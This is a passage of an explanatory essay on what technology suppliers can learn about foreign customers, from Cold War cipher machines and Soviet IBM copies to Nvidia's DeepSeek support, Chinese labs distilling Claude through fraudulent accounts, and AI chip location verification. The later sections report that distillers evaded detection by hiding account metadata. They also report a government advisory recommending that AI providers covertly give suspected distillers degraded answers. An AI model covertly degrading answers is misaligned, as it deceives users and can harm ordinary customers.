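A government that buys a theoretically unbreakable cipher machine can still have its messages read. Until the mid-1980s Turkey encrypted its diplomatic messages with a French machine that used one-time tapes. Each tape held a random stream of bits, which the machine added to the message without carrying, the same way Crypto AG's electronic machines combined their own bit streams with messages. If the tape is truly random, at least as long as the message and never reused, no amount of computing power will break the cipher. But Turkey used the system incorrectly, and both Western and Eastern bloc agencies read its messages.

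Crypto Museum does not explain the mistake. The best-known error with one-time tapes is to use the same one twice. Suppose the tape is 0011:

- The first message is 1011, and 1011 + 0011 = 1000.
- The second message is 0110, and 0110 + 0011 = 0101.

An eavesdropper who intercepts both results can add them, which gives 1000 + 0101 = 1101. The tape cancels out, so 1101 is also the sum of the two original messages. If the eavesdropper guesses that the first message was 1011, adding it to 1101 gives 0110, the second message. With longer messages, a wrong guess would usually produce nonsense, so the eavesdropper can tell when a guess is right.

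Turkey knew its system was vulnerable and looked for a replacement. The Dutch company Philips made a secure machine called Aroflex for NATO. The NSA discovered that Turkey wanted to order more of these than it needed and use the extras for diplomatic messages. Turkey rejected the civilian version, which Siemens sold and Dutch naval intelligence could read, probably because it expected that version to be insecure. The NSA, the Dutch intelligence service and Philips then built a special model for Turkey that looked like a genuine Aroflex but was a modified version of the civilian machine inside. The Americans could keep reading Turkish diplomatic messages, but the Germans no longer could.

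Egypt also looked elsewhere. It had complained about its Crypto AG machines for years, but Kjell-Ove Widman, the company's mathematician, noticed that the Egyptians were criticising features unrelated to security and concluded that they were guessing. Egypt eventually bought from an Austrian company, Mils Electronic, which the BND controlled at the time. It is unclear whether this let anyone read Egypt's messages. Crypto Museum points out that most Mils equipment used one-time systems, which are secure if used properly.

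Customers who distrusted one supplier could end up buying from another that worked with codebreakers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its former allies no longer wanted Soviet cipher machines, and Crypto AG's owners saw them as a new market. But customers sometimes benefited from staying with a supplier, as Syria did when a Crypto AG engineer repaired its voice encryptor.

The leaked histories behind these accounts probably leave out customers who quietly found a secure machine. But the histories are good evidence that a government could be right to distrust its supplier and still have no reliable way to choose a better one.

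### Soviet copies of IBM computers

A state can also build a technology at home from a foreign design. In 1964 IBM introduced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Most Soviet computers could not run one another's programs. In 1966 the Moscow institute planning a new Soviet series produced a report that referred favourably to System/360, according to an essay published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The Soviet Union and its allies later copied IBM's design in a series called Ryad.

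*Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a popular history, explains that the earlier Soviet BESM-6 computer had shown that domestic technology could approach the Western standard but not surpass it. A proven design was expected to reach mass production sooner, and it would let Soviet users run IBM's large library of programs. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) recounts that some people opposed the decision because they found it degrading.

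According to another essay from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Soviet engineers already knew every important feature of System/360 except the eight-bit byte, the group of eight bits that IBM used as its basic unit of data. Soviet machines grouped bits differently, which made it hard to exchange information with IBM computers. On this account, the Soviet Union adopted IBM's design mainly for compatibility.

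American analysts could compare the copies with machines they knew well. In 1973 the CIA matched most of the planned Ryad models with IBM counterparts to judge what each could do. By 1980 it could also predict the direction of Soviet development. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) concluded that Moscow had committed itself to keeping its future general-purpose computers compatible with IBM's design.

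But the CIA could not infer exactly what was in the Ryad copies from its knowledge of the IBM originals. No Ryad model matched an IBM one in every respect. An East German model, the ES-1040, ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, but Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on the smaller ES-1020 failed. The ES-1040 also combined features that IBM had never put into a single machine. The CIA acknowledged that it had too little information to compare the circuits' logic precisely and knew little about disk units and printers.

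IBM did not sell or repair these computers, so it had no orders or service records that could show who was using them. Some of what the CIA knew came from Soviet openness about a civilian programme. The Soviet Union had displayed the computers publicly, and a member of its Academy of Sciences had told American businessmen about the decision to build them. The CIA would have learned much less about a secret military project that used the same IBM design.

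Copying did not close the gap with the West. By 1973 the Ryad computer programme was at least three years late. Moscow had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but the CIA expected only a few hundred. The ES-1030 cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, roughly five times as much as its IBM counterpart. Planners wanted 35,000 machines running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980, but the bloc and its successor states had built only somewhat more than 15,000 by the time the programme ended in 1998.

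The CIA estimated that Soviet bloc general-purpose computers were about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of about fifteen years. The forecast agrees with Sagdeev's later estimate of the Soviet lag.

It is less clear how much of the lag came from copying. A country that copies finished products starts behind, and the CIA found that some Western designs had misled Soviet engineers because the designs had not been fully proven in production. But in 1973 the agency had judged that copying IBM was a sound idea, and had blamed the delays on poor components, outdated manufacturing and weak coordination. An original Soviet design would have faced the same problems.

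The copies also left the West with leverage over Soviet manufacturing. The United States, France, Britain and Japan had already supplied machinery for making important Ryad components, and Moscow was trying to buy complete automated factories for integrated circuits and magnetic tape. The CIA thought the speed of Soviet mass production of the computers would depend critically on further Western help. Western governments also learned from the attempts to buy factories which processes Soviet industry had not mastered.

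### China after the Snowden disclosures

Edward Snowden's documents, which newspapers began publishing in June 2013, gave Chinese officials a new argument for replacing American technology. After the revelations about PRISM and the intercepted routers, Chinese buyers could no longer rely on an American company's honesty alone to protect them.

The effect on sales is hard to measure. In November 2013 the American network equipment maker Cisco announced that its orders from China had fallen 18 percent in the latest quarter. But orders also fell 18 percent in India and Mexico, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia, so weak demand in emerging economies may have been partly responsible. The comparison is imperfect because Snowden's documents had also angered people in Brazil and Mexico by exposing NSA spying on their presidents. A widely quoted loss of about $22 billion to $35 billion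 for American cloud companies was a three-year forecast. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published it in August 2013, before anyone could have measured the damage.

Chinese government purchasing gives somewhat better evidence. Reuters reported in February 2015 that Cisco had 60 products on the central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. The number of approved foreign technology brands fell by a third, while the number with security-related products fell by more than half. Beijing would have had less reason to single out security products if it had only wanted to help Chinese manufacturers. But the comparison starts before the disclosures, so they cannot explain all of the decline.

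China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology for years before the Snowden leaks. A 2006 national plan aimed to bring that dependence below 30 percent by 2020, and rules issued in 2007 required operators of the more sensitive information systems to choose security products from Chinese-owned makers. The leaks strengthened this policy and made it easier to justify. They probably also persuaded some buyers who had preferred foreign products for their quality to switch, but the available sales figures don't distinguish them from buyers who were following government policy.

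Even without Snowden's disclosures, American leverage gave Beijing good reason to keep replacing foreign technology with domestic products. Fortune (2024) described a years-long drive to remove foreign technology from the Chinese government, which it attributed to worry about relying on foreign products and the leverage this gave Washington. Two ministries issued procurement guidelines telling government departments to stop using Microsoft's Windows operating system and computers with foreign processors, such as Intel's. By then the United States had restricted sales to Huawei and banned exports of advanced AI chips to China.

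In January 2026 Beijing extended the replacement effort to security software in Chinese companies. Three people briefed on the matter told Reuters that the authorities had instructed firms to stop using products from more than a dozen American and Israeli companies (The Star, *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software*, 2026). Bloomberg News saw a directive that told organisations to identify these products and replace them with Chinese ones by the end of June, The Edge Singapore reported. The companies included the American firms Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet and Israel's Check Point.

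Aaj News' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026) reports that the authorities feared the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. It could do so without a backdoor, because security products inspect a customer's files and network traffic, and many send suspicious samples to the manufacturer for analysis. None of the three reports contains evidence that the named companies had passed Chinese data to a government.

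It is also unclear how far the replacement has gone. Reuters could not establish how many Chinese companies had received the notice. On 6 August 2026, five weeks after the deadline, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a national security review of the products Palo Alto Networks sells in the country, according to Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026). The review suggests that some Chinese customers were still using them.

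### When access survives

How much a customer knows affects how completely it can shut a rival out. Moscow had a source who could tell it which ciphers the Americans had broken, so it replaced them all within months. Egypt had only suspicions and could not tell whether its next supplier was any safer. China's replacement programmes exclude foreign products as a class, so they can remove backdoors that nobody has discovered, although Chinese engineers may introduce accidental weaknesses.

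Access is also more likely to survive if the customer cannot operate without exposing itself. In the Korean War, Soviet air doctrine required ground controllers to direct fighter pilots closely by radio. American listeners passed what they heard to their own pilots, disguised as radar reports. When enemy pilots switched to very high frequencies, which travel only in a direct line, the listeners near Seoul could no longer hear them, so the US Air Force moved the listening post to an island off North Korea. Johnson reports that American fighters later shot down fifteen enemy aircraft in one day without a loss, although none of the fifteen had appeared on American radar.

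The rival's intelligence service must also be ready to replace what it loses. In March 1950 an American intelligence board approved more work on Chinese communications, but according to Hatch and Benson the codebreakers needed nearly two years to process China's military messages effectively. Old intercepts can help in the meantime. In 1951 American codebreakers working on Soviet intelligence messages from the 1940s identified Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had been spying for Moscow, even though the Soviet Union had long since changed its ciphers.

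Most of the access that remained in these cases came from intercepting communications, which the United States could do whether or not it had sold the equipment. A company that loses a customer has no comparable way to keep learning about that customer.

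## What do American suppliers now learn about Chinese AI development?

American companies learn most about Chinese AI labs from services those labs are not supposed to use. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but in February 2026 it reported that three Chinese labs had used them through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could see from the usage logs which abilities the labs wanted for their own models, and in one case it was watching before the lab released the model it was training. Companies that make or sell chips know how many they have shipped but often cannot tell who ends up using them.

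### Counting chips from Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia publishes its revenue by country, so outsiders can divide its China revenue by chip prices to estimate how many chips it sold there. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from a Washington think tank, puts Nvidia's disclosed sales to China at more than $9 billion between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023. During that year Nvidia could lawfully sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower chip-to-chip connections.

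The same report includes figures for estimating a rough price. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, estimated that the Chinese lab DeepSeek and the hedge fund that owns it had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips of four types and had spent $1.63 billion on the servers containing them.

- Price: $1.63 billion ÷ 60,000 = about $27,000 per chip
- Quantity: $9 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 330,000 chips

Both inputs are doubtful. The $9 billion includes products that few people use for AI. The $27,000 includes a share of the cost of the whole server, so Nvidia does not receive all of it. Half of the 60,000 chips were H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia introduced after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. If only $6 billion of the revenue came from AI chips, that would be about 220,000 chips at $27,000 each, or 400,000 if Nvidia received only $15,000 per chip.

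Even an exact total would not show who owned the chips or what the owners were training. Nvidia's figures are also based on billing location, which may not be the country where the chips end up.

Export licence applications can fill some of these gaps because they name the buyer and the intended use. Under the rule that allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China from January 2026, exporters must also certify that the chips will not serve military users. Commerce Department officers can visit a buyer after delivery to check, but in China they need the Ministry of Commerce's cooperation. The department keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell what officials have learned from them. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, described the bureau that enforces the rules as underfunded.

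Lawful sales may now generate few records. According to Lohn, the Commerce Secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October. Its outlook for the following quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). An estimate of China's chip supply based on that revenue would be zero, but Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled and remotely used chips probably made up almost half of China's AI compute.

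### Megaspeed's tenants

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without being Nvidia's customer. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Nvidia could see that it had a very large customer in Southeast Asia, but Megaspeed was in a much better position to know what the firms renting the servers were doing.

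Megaspeed is also suspected of sending chips into China, which it denies. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). American authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. But Bloomberg found that Nvidia chips kept arriving after that, as Stanciuc reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

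One possible explanation is that other companies build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell those. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that restricted chips turned up in a data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive, and that Bloomberg traced one rack to the server maker Gigabyte Technology. A supplier that stops its own deliveries may therefore lose information about a customer who is still receiving its products.

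Journalists have found other users through documents that do not come from the supplier. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) covers buyers that American rules were supposed to exclude. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit would use the same subtraction that UN inspectors applied to Iraq's growth medium, and it would also depend on the customer's honesty about where the missing items went.

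### Nvidia's engineers and DeepSeek

Nvidia's support staff learned much more about DeepSeek than they could have from sales records. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent the Commerce Secretary a letter based on Nvidia's internal records. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that Nvidia personnel had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which means fitting the training method and software to the chips DeepSeek owned.

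The records, which cover 2024, include the amount of computing that went into DeepSeek-V3, the model the lab released that December. The full training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. DeepSeek's technical report says the lab used 2,048 of these chips:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 = about 1,360 hours, or 57 days

Anyone at Nvidia with these numbers would have known which chips DeepSeek was using, how many it needed and how long a model took to train. That is good evidence of a lab's methods and efficiency. But DeepSeek published the same GPU-hour total when it released the model, so the figure Moolenaar quotes does not prove that Nvidia knew it before everyone else. The engineers probably learned more from the work itself, such as which parts of the training were slow, but the letter does not describe this.

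The support records also have large gaps. The GPU-hour total covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments. SemiAnalysis claimed that DeepSeek and its parent also had at least 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not lawfully sell to China. A customer with illegal chips would have had good reason not to mention them to Nvidia's staff. American agencies later accused DeepSeek of training its models partly on answers taken from American models, and an engineer tuning software for the H800 might not have noticed this.

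Nvidia's engineers also did not recognise DeepSeek as a military supplier, and the company treated it as an ordinary commercial customer. The committee says that Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation offices have reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models, but it accepts that no public information linked the lab to the military when Nvidia was helping it. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, so the lab itself may not know everyone who uses them.

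In its reply, published in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026), Nvidia said China had more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it made no sense for that military to depend on American technology. This is an argument about motive. The reply did not address the help Nvidia's staff had given DeepSeek or the committee's evidence that the military uses DeepSeek's models.

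The records are the clearest public example of supplier access through technical support, although the letter quotes only short passages from them and Moolenaar wants strict limits on chip sales. The drawback of this access is that Nvidia's engineers could learn how DeepSeek trained its models only while helping to train them better.

### TSMC and the order from Sophgo

A contract manufacturer knows a chip's design in complete detail because it has to print every layer. But TSMC did not know that it was making parts for Huawei, which American export rules had barred it from supplying since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a *die* (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC.

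The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and notified the US Commerce Department. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei, but in January 2025 the department added Sophgo to the list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

TSMC had accurate records of what it had made, how many and when. But the records named Sophgo as the customer, and neither the order nor the design led TSMC to Huawei in time. TechInsights made the connection by working backwards from Huawei's finished product, by which time Huawei already had the dies.

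In January 2025 the Commerce Department responded with a rule requiring manufacturers to presume that many advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless an approved designer or packaging company is involved. The rule partly makes up for what manufacturers cannot see by putting more of the burden of proof on their customers.

### What prompts reveal about a lab's plans

AI companies can keep a record of each request to their models, and these records are unusually informative when a lab is using distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The lab has to ask the stronger model for examples of whatever it wants its own model to learn.

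Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of three Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic identified the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
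| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, control of a computer, image recognition | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Account data and technical infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's product plans |

A supplier could learn from the prompts how a lab was training its model and what it was training the model to do. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A lab can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers so that it gives more of them. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would produce examples for teaching another model to reason. Anthropic thinks the politically sensitive questions were probably meant to train DeepSeek's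 models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the work from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A chip supplier would have had no comparable way to see such a quick change in a lab's plans.

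Like the Soviet shopping list that Vetrov gave the French, these requests indicate what a lab lacks and considers worth the effort to get. They are weaker evidence of a lab's overall priorities, since a lab may distil whatever is easiest to copy and develop its most important ideas itself. Suppliers also cannot tell from the logs how much compute a lab has, what other data it uses or how much the copied answers improved its model.

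Anthropic had reasons to present the activity as serious, since it competes with these labs, supports export controls and argued in the same report that its findings strengthened the case for them. But other evidence supports its account. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found entities using American models' output to train domestic rivals. China's own publications therefore showed some of what Anthropic saw in its logs, but not the account data or the daily changes in traffic.

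Usage logs can show what Chinese users do with AI as well as how labs build it. In February 2025 OpenAI published a threat report about accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring protests on Western social media. The users claimed that the tool's findings went to Chinese officials, which OpenAI could not confirm. The tool seemed to run on other companies' models, including one from Meta that anyone can download, so OpenAI's logs covered people's work on the tool but not its operation.

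### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were the three Anthropic had already accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes an advisory that matches companies with the models they targeted. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot distilled 18 American models.

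The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. That is a much stronger claim than saying the companies distilled a lot, and the agencies cannot establish it from usage logs alone. To know how important the copied answers were, they would also need to know what else went into the Chinese models.

Some of the dates also don't fit. According to SecureWorld, the advisory says DeepSeek's distillation fed the training of V3 and R1, and lists Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among the models it targeted. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either of those American models came out, so the American models could have helped only with later versions. The earlier GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to the original versions.

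The evidence for Beijing's role is weaker. The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but according to SecureWorld, the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Some of the advisory also appears to rely on what companies had already disclosed. It repeats that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, for example, so it only partly serves as independent confirmation of Anthropic's account.

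### Banned accounts and resellers

An AI company that bans an account stops receiving its prompts, and if the user returns under another name, the company has to identify them again. Anthropic found that three Chinese labs bought access through resellers who replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. The three labs' 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer, so Anthropic had to find the pattern across many accounts.

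Intermediaries can also remove the details that identify a lab. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies warned of services that "automatically obfuscate user metadata to avoid detection". This metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as the account and the network address. Without it, an AI company may still notice that somebody is distilling its model and which abilities they want, but it will find it much harder to identify them.

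Publishing the findings may have made this worse. In February Anthropic revealed that it had used account data to identify individual researchers, and by September the agencies were describing automated systems for removing such data. The labs may have started removing it earlier, but Anthropic's report gave them a good reason to. American officials faced a similar risk in 1986, when President Reagan quoted Libya's decrypted messages.

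The advisory recommended that AI companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers, for instance with less detailed reasoning. The lab would gain less, but it would have no obvious reason to leave, so the company could keep watching the account. Like the altered chips and turbines sent to Soviet buyers, the worse answers could be detected by someone who suspected the alteration, in this case by comparing answers from several accounts. Ordinary customers could also receive worse answers by mistake and never find out. Lohn told the congressional commission that leaked Anthropic code already contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

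### What the government can obtain

A government does not automatically learn what its companies know. Nvidia's records of its work with DeepSeek date from 2024, but Moolenaar's letter about them came in January 2026, after his committee had asked for documents. It is not publicly known whether any American agency had seen the records earlier.

Nvidia had surprised the government before. CSIS reports that the officials who wrote the October 2022 export rules expected the company to need years to design a compliant chip. They did not know that Nvidia could change finished chips by blowing tiny electrical fuses built into them, which is how it slowed the connections on the A100 to make the A800. Former officials said it was clear inside the government by December 2022 that the rules were not working as intended, but the administration did not close the gap until October 2023.

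Officials have several ways to get information from suppliers:

- The Commerce Department receives licence applications directly, because exporters cannot sell restricted chips without them.
- Criminal investigators can generally get account details from an AI company with a subpoena, but need a warrant for the content of messages.
- Intelligence agencies may be able to use the law behind PRISM, but orders under it are secret, so the public cannot tell whether an AI company has received one.
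- Companies can volunteer information. Anthropic said that it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other labs, cloud providers and "relevant authorities".

Voluntary sharing is the best documented of these for distillation, but it is still fairly improvised. Lohn named two NSA centres that can receive threat information from companies and use it to inform government operations, and urged Congress to stabilise and staff them. In an April 2026 memo, covered in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the White House promised that the government would pass information to AI companies in return. But SecureWorld notes that the September advisory called for more sharing without settling who would organise it or what legal protection companies would have.

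Companies and officials may also want to use the same logs differently. A company that finds a distiller usually wants to stop it, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep watching, as the agencies following A. Q. Khan did. A government has to accuse the distiller to punish it, which can reveal how the company found it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models, according to KEYT.

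### Spying through AI chips

In the cases above, companies learned about customers through ordinary business or by looking for abuse, and officials and journalists later obtained some of that information. None of the cases involves an intelligence agency reading data through an AI chip or secretly altering one. This is only weak evidence that no agency has tried, since Crypto AG's owners stayed hidden for almost fifty years. But the known cases do not show that selling chips to China lets the United States see inside Chinese data centres.

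The main public spying allegation involving Nvidia is about information going to China, not coming from it. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that American intelligence agencies had concluded that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, was passing information to Beijing. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. China denies the allegation, and the agencies' evidence is not public. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that its secrets or national security had been compromised, but it opened an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Jensen Huang.

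He resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia had reinstated him by 25 November. That day, CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reported that lawmakers and states were questioning whether the company had skirted export rules. If the allegation is true, a large customer gave Chinese intelligence a route to the head of the most important American chip supplier.

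## Can exported AI chips be tracked or switched off, and how does China respond?

Nvidia can check roughly where some of its chips are if the owner runs Nvidia's software. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software. There is no public evidence that anyone can remotely switch off an exported AI chip. Chinese regulators nevertheless raised that possibility about Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, and officials later urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip.

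American proposals for controlling chips after a sale range from trackers in shipping boxes to chips that stop working without regular permission. The more intrusive ones would give the United States more access or leverage, but also give customers more reason to buy elsewhere.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

American authorities have secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Reuters disclosed this in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes its report. Reuters described one shipment in 2024 that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging or the servers. Investigators have used the same method for decades on other restricted goods, such as aircraft parts.

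A tracker of this kind follows the box or the server, not the chip. It can lead investigators to a warehouse or a middleman, but it is useless once its battery runs out or somebody finds it. Smugglers already look for trackers, and an American court filing from the same month quoted one telling another to check carefully for one. The method suits a criminal case against a few suspects, but it could not monitor hundreds of thousands of chips for years.

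### Timing a chip's reply

*Location verification* checks roughly where a chip is, usually from signal travel times. A server in a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip, and using a new number each time prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The server measures how long the reply took.

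Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

5 × 200 = 1,000 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. The owner can add more delay, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. A private radio or laser link could carry signals faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond through air or space, but even then the chip would have to be within 1,500 km.

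Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is across the border in Malaysia. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away in southern China, would take at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen. The owner could not have an ordinary computer in Malaysia answer instead, because it would have to send the number to Shenzhen for the chip to sign.

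A reply in 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, an area that includes both Malaysia and Shenzhen. The chip could be in China, or in Malaysia with a slow connection. A regulator would have a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

The server's location also matters. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would rule out China only if it took less than about 1.4 milliseconds. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that scale, an extra third of a millisecond of network delay is enough to make the result unreliable.

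*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, favoured signal timing over satellite positioning (GPS) because timing is harder to fake, though less precise. The paper also found that a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap.

The method has other gaps. If somebody copied a chip's secret key, a computer in Malaysia could answer for the chip while it sat in Shenzhen. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet so that it never answers. A chip that doesn't answer may have been smuggled, but it may also have broken down, be in storage or be in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security.

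*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that location checks would help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", mainly by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. But CSET also found significant shortcomings, which it thought had received too little attention. It recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads, and a single body to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands.

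A correct location also does not identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba and other Chinese firms would have passed a location check as long as they stayed in Southeast Asia. If the United States had approved a chip's sale to China, the check would mostly confirm that it was there. Location verification can catch smugglers, but it would add little to what American suppliers know about Chinese labs.

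### What Nvidia's software reports

A supplier would learn more from data on how a chip is used than from its location. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and combines signal delay with *telemetry*, the measurements that servers send automatically. These can include power use, temperature and how busy each chip is.

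Such measurements are clues to what a data centre is doing. Thousands of chips running at nearly full load for weeks are probably training a model, while a load that rises in the daytime and falls at night looks more like a service answering users' questions. The measurements would not normally show what the model was or who had rented the chips, and an owner could disguise the pattern by running pointless calculations. Nvidia would learn less from the measurements than Anthropic learned from Chinese labs' prompts, but much more than it learns from invoices.

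Installing Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia introduced it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company presented this as a way to fight smuggling. Nvidia also created the post of compliance chief, reporting to Jensen Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

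The requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, but it won't reach a smuggler who buys servers second-hand and has no contract with Nvidia. If a neocloud has bought 10,000 chips and only 7,000 ever appear in the software, though, Nvidia will know to ask about the other 3,000.

### Chips that need permission to keep working

A chip could be designed to run only while it holds a valid licence. The issuer would sign a digital licence for a single chip, valid for 90 days, for example. The chip would check the signature and count down the time, then slow down or stop unless the owner supplied a new licence. It would not need an internet connection, since someone could bring the licence file into the data centre on a memory stick. The issuer could also refuse to renew a licence until the owner had passed a location check or reported how the chip was being used.

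Licensing chips for 90 days at a time would greatly increase American leverage. When the United States stops selling chips to a country, that country keeps the ones it already has. Washington could use the licences to shut all of those down within three months. Smuggled chips would also stop working when their licences ran out, even if nobody knew where they were.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes mature methods for restricting where a chip can be used. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters he planned a bill to stop AI chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. But no company is known to export AI chips that need the US government's regular permission to run, and the bill now before Congress would not require such chips.

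### The Chip Security Act

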